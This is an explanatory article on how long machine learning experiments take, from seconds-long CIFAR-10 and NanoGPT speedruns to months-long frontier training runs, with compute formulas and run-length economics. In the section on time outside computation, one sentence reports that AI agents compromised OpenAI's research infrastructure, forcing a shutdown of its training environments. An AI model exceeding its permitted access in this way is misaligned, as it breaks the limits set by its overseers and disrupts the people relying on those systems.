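# Experiment turnaround times and iteration cycles in machine learning research

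## What a machine learning experiment is and why its length matters

Machine learning research advances by experiment. A researcher changes one part of the recipe for building an AI model, trains a model with the new recipe, and measures whether it does better than a model trained with the original. The *turnaround time* of an experiment is the calendar time from deciding on it to having a result that can guide the next decision. It ranges from a few minutes to several months.

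These times affect what an AI system would have to be good at before it could do AI research without people. If the research consists mostly of quick experiments with measurable results, the system might need only short-horizon skill, meaning competence at tasks where feedback comes soon. If the decisive feedback takes months, because nobody can tell whether an idea works until a very large model includes it, the system might also need to plan and judge over months, and that skill could cost far more to train. The biological anchors forecast, a 2020 attempt to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, represents this with a quantity called the effective horizon length.

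People who study the automation of AI research disagree about where it will lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, academics and forecasters. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues link this split to different assumptions about how AI research works, and doubt that new data will settle it. Assumptions about how long experiments take and how much a short one reveals are of this kind, but they can be checked against records of real experiments.

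### Training a model

Most of the experiments relevant to this question involve language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Small research models have millions of parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions or more.

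Training sets the parameters. The computer feeds the model a batch of text and computes its predictions (the forward pass). It then computes the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted the actual next tokens. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and one that gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.4. Next the computer works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss (the backward pass) and moves each parameter slightly in that direction. This completes one step. Kaplan and colleagues usually trained for 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each. A *training run* is one execution of this whole process.

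Developers train large models in stages. *Pretraining* is the stage just described, in which the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Pretraining text is ready before the run begins, but reinforcement learning also takes time during the run for the model to write its attempts token by token and for software to score them.

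### One pass through the cycle

An *iteration cycle* is one full pass from an idea through code, run and analysis to the next idea. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings. O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American occupations. OpenAI adopted the six headings in *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. The table applies the headings to an invented experiment that tests whether a model reaches a lower loss if researchers first remove duplicate web pages from its training text.

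| Phase | In the duplicate-pages experiment | What takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose this question over others and reserve chips for it | Human judgement |
| Design | Settle the model size, the amount of text and the comparison | Human judgement |
| Build | Write the program that finds duplicates; prepare both sets of text | Work by people or agents, with some processing |
| Run | Train one model on each set and evaluate both | Machines |
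| Analyse | Compare the losses; look for bugs and flukes | Work by people or agents |
| Communicate | Report the result to whoever decides what comes next | People |

Human and machine time are less separate than they appear in the table. Epoch AI's "Run" category includes monitoring runs in progress and restoring them when something goes wrong, which has traditionally meant an engineer checking graphs at odd hours. Agents now do much of this work. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October 2026, its agents succeeded without help at 79% of the run-monitoring tasks researchers gave them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

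Toner and colleagues divide the work more roughly, into scientist tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting surprises, allocating computing power) and engineer tasks (writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments from crashing). So far agents have taken on more of the engineering than the science. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Output volume is a poor measure of importance, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and a data pipeline takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI reports that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue, so they do still seem to handle most of the "Decide" phase.

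### How long the machine part takes

For pretraining, a short formula gives the length of the run:

time = 6 × parameters × training tokens / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The numerator is the amount of arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The denominator is how fast the chips actually do it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave the same relation in its 2023 guide *Transformer Math 101*.

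The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. (Chip makers count a multiply-and-add as 2 when they advertise speeds, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* does the same.) The backward pass takes about 4 more, because each layer of the network needs two calculations of the same size as the forward one. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, a result the layer below needs for its own calculation.

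The count is approximate, and it is worth knowing where it goes wrong:

- It ignores the cost of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the text. By the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues, this adds a share equal to the context length divided by twelve times the width of the network. At 1,024 tokens of context and a width of 2,048, that is 4%. At 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it is about 200%, and the simple formula is off by a factor of three.
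- Researchers differ on which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into numbers, whereas DeepMind's later Chinchilla study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. For a large model the choice hardly matters. For a network with 12 layers and a width of 768 it is the difference between about 85 million and 124 million parameters, and quick experiments use small networks.
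- To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. EleutherAI puts the extra cost at no more than one additional forward pass, which would turn the 6 into at most 8.

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that a run achieves. It is always below one, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. EleutherAI's rule of thumb is that a run should get at least 120 trillion FLOP per second from an Nvidia A100. The chip's advertised peak is 312 trillion, so the rule sets a minimum utilisation of about 38%.

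Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to the Chinchilla results, this ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Eight chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, together deliver 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the run takes 37,500 seconds, a little over 10 hours. A researcher who starts it in the evening has a trained model the next morning. The duplicate-pages experiment needs two such runs, so it takes one night on 16 chips or most of a day on 8.

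A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times the arithmetic and would keep the same 8 chips busy for 43 days. Teachers at Linköping University (2025) used an example closer to commercial practice, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They calculated that training it takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 150 days on 480 A100 chips at 40% utilisation. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the 8 chips in the first example roughly 5,000 years.

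More chips shorten a training run only up to a point. Each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so the steps must run in order, and extra chips help mainly by dividing up the text within a step. Engineers can put more text into each step and take fewer steps. This works well until the batch, the text processed in one step, reaches what Kaplan and colleagues call the critical batch size, which was 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train. Beyond that size, a bigger batch saves few steps and wastes much of the added computation. At 1 million tokens per step, the 20-billion-token run still takes 20,000 sequential steps, regardless of the number of chips.

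The formula also leaves out time spent on anything other than computation, such as waiting for chips to come free, restarting after a hardware failure and testing the finished model. Reinforcement learning also depends on isolated software environments in which models act during training. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that provided these environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning computation dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, though OpenAI had lost no chips.

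### Latency and throughput

*Latency* is how long one result takes to arrive, and *throughput* is how many results arrive per week. Either can change without the other, and much confusion about faster research comes from treating them as the same thing.

Suppose the researcher now has 64 chips and eight experiments to run, each the size of the worked example. She can run all eight at the same time on 8 chips each and get every result after about 10 hours. Or she can run them one at a time on all 64 chips. If the work divides perfectly, each experiment then takes about 1.3 hours, and the eighth still finishes after about 10 hours. Throughput is the same either way, around 130 runs a week if the chips never idle. But if she runs them one at a time, she sees the first result after 1.3 hours and can change the other seven in light of it. This helps a lot if each experiment depends on the result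 of the last, as when she is looking for the cause of a failure. It hardly helps if she only wants to compare eight values of the same setting, and running those at the same time avoids the efficiency lost by spreading one small model over many chips.

Coding agents mainly speed up the phases around the run. Suppose that deciding, designing, building, analysing and communicating take 12 hours of work in total, and the run takes 10.4. The 12 is invented, and real values vary enormously. If agents do the 12 hours of work in a tenth of the time, the cycle shrinks from 22.4 hours to 11.6, or by nearly half. Even if that work took no time, the cycle would still last 10.4 hours. The effect on throughput could be much larger, because agents that work ten times as fast can prepare ten experiments in the time the researcher used to need for one, but running ten experiments at once takes ten times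 the chips. OpenAI says of its own research that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

OpenAI's published figures so far are mostly about throughput. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as use of coding agents increased, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a great deal, so the rise cannot be attributed to the agents alone. A higher count also does not mean that any single experiment produced its result sooner.

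Short loops also sit inside longer ones. A training step takes seconds, a test on a tiny model to see whether the code crashes takes minutes, and an experiment like the worked example takes a night. A line of research includes many such experiments over weeks. At the end of it, as OpenAI describes the process, researchers integrate the most successful ideas into a core training run, which produces the company's next main model. They then learn whether improvements that worked one at a time in small models still work together in a large one. If the core run takes three months and the overnight cycle takes a day, a researcher gets about ninety rounds of quick feedback for each round of slow feedback. A system with only short-horizon skill could take part in all ninety, but how much progress it could make that way depends on how often the quick results agree with the slow one.

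## Experiments that take minutes to days

The fastest complete training runs take a few seconds. Many of them use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. A model trains on 50,000 of the photographs and is tested on how well it classifies the other 10,000. In 2018 DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest, set a target of 94% accuracy and ranked entries by how quickly and how cheaply they reached it. The teaching group fast.ai ranked first for both speed and cost, as Howard (2018) reported in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25; and CIFAR10 for USD 0.26*.

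Programmers have since competed to reach the same 94% accuracy faster. The *hlb-CIFAR10* project cut the time on one Nvidia A100 chip from about 18.1 seconds to under 6.3. Keller Jordan roughly halved that in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) and later reached 2.59 seconds. A solution from the AI company Hiverge takes 1.98 seconds, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

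Most researchers who use CIFAR-10 train more slowly than this. The standard recipe takes seven minutes to reach 96% accuracy on an A100, while the fastest program listed in Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench* takes 27.3 seconds, which is about 15 times faster. Most of that speedup came from reducing the computation by a factor of about 10, from 32.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to 3.1 × 10¹⁵. The remaining factor of 1.5 came from performing more operations per second on the chip.

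### The NanoGPT speedrun

Jordan also started a contest for language models, with rules set out in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Entrants have eight Nvidia H100 chips and must train a model to a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Entrants may change almost anything about the model and the training method, but not the stream of text. They must also repeat the run enough times to show that, if the true average loss missed the target, results as good as theirs would turn up less than 1% of the time.

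The starting point was a program by Andrej Karpathy from May 2024, which took 45 minutes to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. By January 2025 contestants had cut the time to 3 minutes. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes. It later fell to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October 2026 Brunborg published a version that takes 6.7 seconds, in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. This was a larger proportional cut than all the previous records since January 2025 combined.

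### Which changes cut the time

Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target, and the 3-minute version needed 0.73 billion. Tokens fell 14-fold and time fell 15-fold, so the newer program processed text at about the same rate and finished sooner mainly because it needed less of it. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds much the same pattern across the contest's records. The amount of training arithmetic fell roughly in line with the time, and other gains contributed relatively little.

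Contestants reduced the amount of text needed by using Muon, a new optimiser that lets the model learn more from each step. An optimiser is the rule that turns the computed directions of change into adjustments of the parameters. Common optimisers scale the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's adjustments as one matrix and evens out their strength across directions, so that a few directions do not dominate the step. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Jordan estimates that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text, with less than 2% extra time per run. He worked out many of Muon's details on CIFAR-10, where a test took seconds. Developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

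Other changes make each step faster. Adopting FlexAttention, a newly released library for the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, cut the record from 7.2 minutes to about 5. Moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the standard programming framework, cut it from 13.1 minutes to 12. Several later records came from storing numbers at lower precision, which lets the chips process more of them per second.

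METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques for a factor of 3.0, and ideas from within the contest for a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these give roughly the full 31-fold gain. METR also rated the changes by depth. Those that took little or moderate insight produced a factor of about 21, and deeper ones account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. A lot of progress at this scale evidently comes from trying known techniques quickly and keeping whatever works, although METR points out that the record list omits all the failures.

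Unlike the earlier versions, Brunborg's uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens have followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur only one to five times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them, though most of the gain comes from more common phrases. This is a legitimate way to predict text, but the contest originally measured how fast a network learns, and it now also measures how well a program can look things up.

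### How long typical experiments run

Few researchers train models as fast as contest entrants do. Karpathy's later project, nanochat, trains a complete small chatbot, and he reported in January 2026 that it beats the benchmark score of the largest GPT-2 after 3.04 hours on eight H100s. OpenAI needed 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips to train that GPT-2 in 2019, according to figures quoted in Willison (2026). Users of nanochat can first try an idea on a 12-layer version that trains in about five minutes. At the slower end, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes one person's evening project, which ended in a 43-hour run on rented chips.

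The table puts these measured times beside three calculated ones.

| Experiment | Model | Data | Hardware | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, contest version (94%) | Small image network | 50,000 images | 1 A100 | 2.6 seconds |
| Image classifier, standard recipe (96%) | ResNet-18 | 50,000 images | 1 A100 | 7 minutes |
| Pretraining, contest version of early 2025 | 124 million parameters | 0.73 billion tokens | 8 H100s | 3 minutes |
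| Pretraining, nanochat | 26 layers | Web text | 8 H100s | 3 hours |
| Pretraining, Vergnes | 3.8 billion parameters | 65 billion tokens | 8 B200s | 43 hours |
| Fine-tuning (calculated) | 8 billion parameters | 10 million tokens | 1 chip | 13 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning (calculated) | 1.5 billion parameters | 200 steps of 1,024 attempts | 8 chips | 1.6 hours |
| Evaluation only (calculated) | 8 billion parameters | 1,000 problems | 1 chip | 17 minutes |

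The calculated rows use the same chip speed as the worked example, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second after accounting for utilisation. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of text. The fine-tuning row assumes LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The computer doesn't have to work out how to change the frozen parameters, so training takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of about 6. LoRA now has its own speed contest, *lora-speedrun* by Saivineeth147, with a fixed task and fixed hardware.

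Generating text takes up most of the reinforcement learning run. If each attempt is 1,000 tokens long and each chip generates 5,000 tokens per second (an assumed figure, which varies widely with the model and software), the eight chips need about 26 seconds to generate the 1,024 attempts. Training on them takes about 3 seconds. Longer attempts increase generation's share of the time, because in the simplest setup training can't start until the slowest attempt in the batch finishes. The evaluation row involves no training. It assumes answers of 2,000 tokens, generated at 2,000 tokens per second. Comparing ten models on the same chip would take almost three hours.

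### What else fills the turnaround time

The contest time excludes compiling, the step before the run in which software translates the program into efficient instructions for the chip. In early 2025 this took around 5 minutes on first use, longer than the 3-minute run. One optional setting, which Jordan banned, added about 25 minutes of compiling and saved about 3 seconds of the timed run. That made sense for a contestant trying to set a record, but it made the experiment several times slower for a researcher who wanted an answer.

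In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three Yale students describe in unusual detail how they set one record. They tried a couple of dozen approaches, most of which made the result worse. Each idea first got a single run of about 80 seconds, which eliminated around a third. The rest got eight runs each, or about 11 minutes of training, because the effects they were looking for were about the size of the random differences between runs. If compiling took them the same 5 minutes, training took only about a fifth of the first test's total time.

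Their successful change also shows how contestants turn a better loss into a shorter run. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 training steps saved 1.64 seconds on their machine, but the loss rose to 3.283, above the 3.28 target. They then let each part of the network's attention mechanism subtract some of the information that repeats the current token. This added 36 trainable parameters and brought the loss back under the target. The extra arithmetic took about 1.1 seconds, so the net saving was 0.55 seconds, achieved by changing about 15 lines of code.

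In at least one respect, bugs were a bigger problem for the students than slow runs. Several of their experiments began with faulty code, so they could not tell whether an early difference in loss came from the idea being tested. To catch such bugs, they required every new component to start switched off and checked that the modified model produced exactly the same numbers as the original before its first training step. This check needs no training. METR describes a setting in the contest code that the compiled program had silently ignored for months, until an AI agent working on a record noticed it. An experiment on that setting would have run without error and found no effect. A researcher could mistake that for a real negative result and drop a good idea.

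In a shared cluster, researchers also wait for chips. AI companies rarely publish how long, but queueing theory gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a team shares one block of eight chips, jobs arrive at random, and their lengths vary at random around an average (technically, exponentially). Then

average wait = average job length × busy share / (1 − busy share)

where the busy share is the fraction of time that the chips are in use. At 50%, the average wait equals one average job. At 80% it is four jobs, and at 95% it is nineteen, so a ten-minute experiment waits more than three hours. Real clusters do better than this, since a large pool of chips smooths out the arrivals and managers can let short jobs go first. But an organisation that keeps its expensive chips almost fully busy will tend to make its researchers wait, and that can matter more to turnaround time than halving the length of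 the run.

Short jobs have the advantage that they can run when chips would otherwise be idle. Over two weeks in 2026, coding agents at the computing company Prime Intellect used idle chips to do about 10,000 runs on a variant of the contest, as described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*. The runs took about 14,000 H200 hours in total, an average of 1.4 chip-hours each, or around ten minutes on eight chips.

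Preparation can save time too. Vergnes specified each run in a single configuration file, so he could try a different optimiser or data set by changing one line. He debugged on a single consumer graphics card before renting the eight larger chips. Setting this up took some work, but by his account it saved at least as much work when the first training problem arose.

### What a short run leaves out

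When researchers shorten a run, they also change which ideas can succeed in it. The Yale students tested four optimisers that keep a long memory of earlier steps, and none helped. One of them, AdEMAMix, keeps a running average that retains 99.99% of its old value at each step. After 1,440 steps, the run's contributions make up only 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 13%, of the average's full weight, so the run ends before the average has really started to work. The result is therefore very weak evidence about long runs, and the students suggest that these optimisers might still set a record in the contest's longer track, which trains a larger model.

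Heavy tuning creates a similar problem, since a better idea could easily lose to one that has been tuned for longer. Contestants had adjusted the existing recipe by hand for months, and the students found that the last 200 steps almost entirely decided whether a run met the target. A new learning rate schedule had to beat one already tuned for those steps. Every schedule the students tried did no better than the existing one, which they attributed to the new schedules being untuned. They had more success adding to the recipe than replacing parts of it, because an addition doesn't have to outperform a tuned counterpart.

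The opposite error is to accept a technique that helps only because the run is short or the model is small. Jordan concedes that some speedrun techniques probably will not scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Brunborg's hints may or may not scale. Some of their benefit may come from giving the model access to text it had no time to train on, which a longer run would supply anyway. On the other hand, Brunborg cites evidence that models barely learn from text they see only once, in which case hints might help large models too. The organisers of Q Labs' *slowrun*, a related contest with separate tracks for different time limits, report that entrants' approaches "vary significantly based on the compute budget".

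Researchers cannot study some questions with models this small. For example, a model with 124 million parameters and a loss of 3.28 writes passable sentences but cannot repair a faulty program, so it is unsuitable for studying how reinforcement learning improves programming. Suppose a small model succeeds in one attempt in 10,000. With 1,024 attempts per step, as in the calculated run in the table, it would succeed about once every ten steps and have nothing to learn from in the others. To compare two training methods, researchers would need a more capable model, longer attempts and a longer run.

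## Frontier training runs that take weeks to months

A *frontier training run* produces one of the most capable models of its time. AI companies now publish little about how long these runs take, so the available figures come partly from outside estimates and partly from smaller developers who document their work in detail.

### Recorded run lengths

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, over 90 to 100 days, according to Lee's (2025) analysis for Epoch AI, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took up to about 90 days. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 (cited in *DeepResearchEval*, 2026), which would take 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 90 to 165 days to train on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

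The best public record of a recent run comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code along with its models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters in about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100s. By the formula for training arithmetic, the main stretch of pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A developer with few chips can therefore spend two months on a run that is far below frontier scale.

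Pretraining took 47 of the 56 days. The researchers trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, first for 9.5 days on 512 chips and then for 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages, one on higher-quality text and one on long documents, added about two and a half days. When running properly, the program processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, the 5.5 trillion tokens would have needed about 780,000 chip-hours, but training on them took about 977,000. Crashes, restarts and other slowdowns evidently accounted for about a fifth of the chip time.

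The researchers were still experimenting during the last nine days. For the first fine-tuning stage, they trained four versions at once for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate, then spent about 12 hours evaluating them and choosing one. The next stage needed only 18 hours of training but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

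Mid-training and post-training can take much more calendar time than their share of the computation suggests. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining its small model took 235,000 chip-hours over 23 days. The two later stages used only 16,000 chip-hours, about 6% of the total, but lasted 17 days. More chips would have done little to shorten the evaluations and decisions between runs.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 language models, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Small differences in the growth rate compound, so over four years a three-month run would grow to 8.6 months at a factor of 1.3 a year and to 15 months at 1.5. The sample includes only models whose run length someone could estimate, which has become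 harder as companies publish less.

### The most economical length for a run

A developer could in principle train a model for several years, but the run would be committed to the methods, and mostly to the chips, available when it started. A competitor who starts later with better ones may overtake it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) formulated this trade-off as a small optimisation problem in *The longest training run*.

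Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants a finished model by a deadline T. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g per year. If the developer buys chips and starts training at time s, the run lasts T − s years, and the total computation is proportional to

e^(g × s) × (T − s)

The first factor rises with a later start, because the chips are better. The second falls, because less time remains. Differentiating with respect to s gives

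e^(g × s) × [g × (T − s) − 1]

which is zero when T − s = 1/g. The best length for the run is therefore 1/g, whatever the deadline or the budget.

Delaying the start by a hundredth of a year improves the chips by g per cent but shortens the run by the same hundredth of a year, which is a smaller share of a longer run. If the run is longer than 1/g years, the better chips outweigh the lost time, so the developer should wait. If it is shorter, the developer should have started earlier.

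Sevilla and colleagues assumed that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, which makes g equal to ln 2 / 2.46, or 0.28, and the best length about 3.5 years. Better algorithms are a second reason to wait, since they let the same chips achieve more, and their growth rate adds to g. The best measurement available in 2022 came from image classifiers, which needed 44 times less computation for the same result after seven years of progress. That adds 0.54 to g and shortens the best length to 1.2 years.

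Epoch AI later estimated algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year and hardware progress at a factor of 1.35 a year. The corresponding exponential growth rates add up to ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the reciprocal of that sum is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (2022 estimate) | 1.3× | 3.5 years |
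| Hardware and algorithms (2022 estimates) | 2.3× | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and algorithms (updated estimates) | 4× | 8.6 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and the budget (2022 estimates) | 6.4× | 6.5 months |

The last row assumes the developer must buy every chip before the run begins, so waiting to start also means a bigger budget. Epoch AI now thinks this matters less, because engineers can add new chips to a run in progress. With the 2022 estimates, allowing for added chips gives 10.2 months, which is still shorter than the 1.2 years in the second row because chips added partway through must run methods chosen at the start.

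Epoch AI's estimated limit on the length of a training run, 8.6 months, has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms will improve. The formula gives 12 months if they improve by a factor of 2 a year and 5.7 months if they improve by a factor of 6. Faster algorithmic progress, including any that comes from automating research, would therefore make long runs less attractive. On the central estimates, the trend in actual run lengths reaches the limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so developers who reach the limit will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

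The same formula implies that a run of length L achieves g × L × e^(1 − g × L) of the maximum. If the best length is 8.6 months, a six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum and a three-month run achieves 67%. A developer who trains for three months could make up the difference with a cluster one and a half times as large. Other considerations can easily outweigh the loss from a shorter run.

Across 95 past training runs with usable data, the average run used chips that were 2.5 years old, and so got about half the computation per dollar that newer chips would have provided. Developers do not seem to have been trading run length against hardware quality. If they had, the longer runs in a given year should have used worse chips than the shorter ones, but this pattern appears only in 2016, for which there are just four runs. Longer runs also consistently got more computation for the price of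 their chips, so according to the model of this trade-off, most developers should have trained for longer.

Two of the model's assumptions probably explain much of the mismatch. Hardware improves in jumps as new chips come out every year or two, so a developer who waits an extra month usually gets the same chip. The model also counts the full price of the chips against a single run, although their owner will keep using them or rent them out. Members of EleutherAI said hardware progress was too hard to predict for them to plan runs around it.

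The longest of those 95 runs lasted six months, in 2019. This rules out only the strictest version of the model, which put the limit at 5.4 months. The data are consistent with the looser limits, but this is fairly weak support, since many other theories would also predict that nobody trains for more than a year.

Epoch AI's researchers have largely conceded the point about motives, and now think developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. GPT-5 seems to be an example. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less computation for its final training run than for GPT-4.5's because competition left too little time to scale up further, though OpenAI probably spent more on the experiments around it. Epoch AI still defends an upper bound of roughly a year on the length of a run, on the grounds that anyone who trains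 for longer will lose to someone who started later. That seems right while progress stays this fast, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long the next run will be.

### Why more chips do not shorten a run indefinitely

Developers can shorten a training run by using more chips and putting more text into each step, but the critical batch size limits how much time this saves.

At each step, the computer averages over the text in the batch to calculate the direction in which to change the model's parameters. A different batch would give a somewhat different direction, so each direction is partly noise. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, so the model improves more per step. Once little noise remains, adding more text hardly changes the direction. Steps still cannot be arbitrarily long, because the best direction changes as the parameters change.

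Kaplan and colleagues used an approximate pair of rules for this in their 2020 study of scaling laws:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

text = minimum text × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text. Quadrupling both the batch size and the number of chips cuts the steps to 1.25 times the minimum but raises the text to 5 times the minimum, so the run takes 63% as long and costs 2.5 times as much. Increasing the batch size further could not bring the run below half its original time.

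In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, the critical batch size increases as the loss falls, from about 0.7 million tokens at a loss of 3.28, the speedrun target, to about 7 million at a loss of 2. So a batch that would be wasteful early in a run can be efficient later, and better models can make use of more chips. The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, chose Muon partly because it allows a larger critical batch size. Their model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token, and they trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. They began with batches of about 100 million tokens and moved to 134 million after the first 4.9 trillion tokens of training.

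Even with batches that large, the run needed about 139,000 sequential steps, which would have taken 16 days at ten seconds per step. Shortening the run further would have required making each step faster by giving each chip less work.

Communication between chips limits how much adding chips speeds up training. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, then the chips average their results. The amount of data they exchange depends on the number of parameters, so it does not shrink when each chip has less text. Suppose a step takes 8 seconds of calculation and 2 seconds of exchange. With eight times as many chips and the same batch, the calculation takes 1 second but the exchange still takes 2, so the step speeds up by a factor of 3.3 rather than 8. Engineers can overlap part of the exchange with calculation. They can also split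 the model across chips, but this creates other data to exchange. Epoch AI puts the utilisation of large distributed runs at around 30–50%, and attributes the shortfall partly to memory bottlenecks and network delays. The EngGPT2 training run averaged 21% and reached 31% at best.

Training runs on more chips also stop more often. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook from Meta's OPT, a 2022 language model. Its engineers used 128 machines with eight chips each, about a thousand chips in total, and could not train for more than a day or two at a stretch because of failures that people had to find and fix. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would stop every 15 to 30 minutes. After each stoppage, the run has to go back to the last saved copy of the parameters, and the working chips must wait for the failed ones.

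Developers can lose much less time to failures than this. Sirovatka and colleagues expected trouble because their B300s were brand new, and they did see recurring faults, which firmware updates later reduced. They kept spare machines ready, made restarts faster and set an alarm for when three minutes passed without a completed step. These measures shorten each interruption, but runs on more chips are still interrupted more often, and more hardware sits idle each time.

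### How a frontier run becomes a routine experiment

New data centres have changed what counts as a large run. Lee calculated that by December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, or about 70 in the time the original run took. This assumes that the whole site is used for training and that the training uses 16-bit numbers, as Lee assumed for GPT-4. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to be capable of more than twice as many runs a month by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to pass 225 a month by the end of 2027.

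With GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 23 runs a month amount to about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate:

- a GPT-4-scale run takes about 32 hours of the site's capacity;
- 10²⁶ FLOP takes a little over 6 days;
- Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month.

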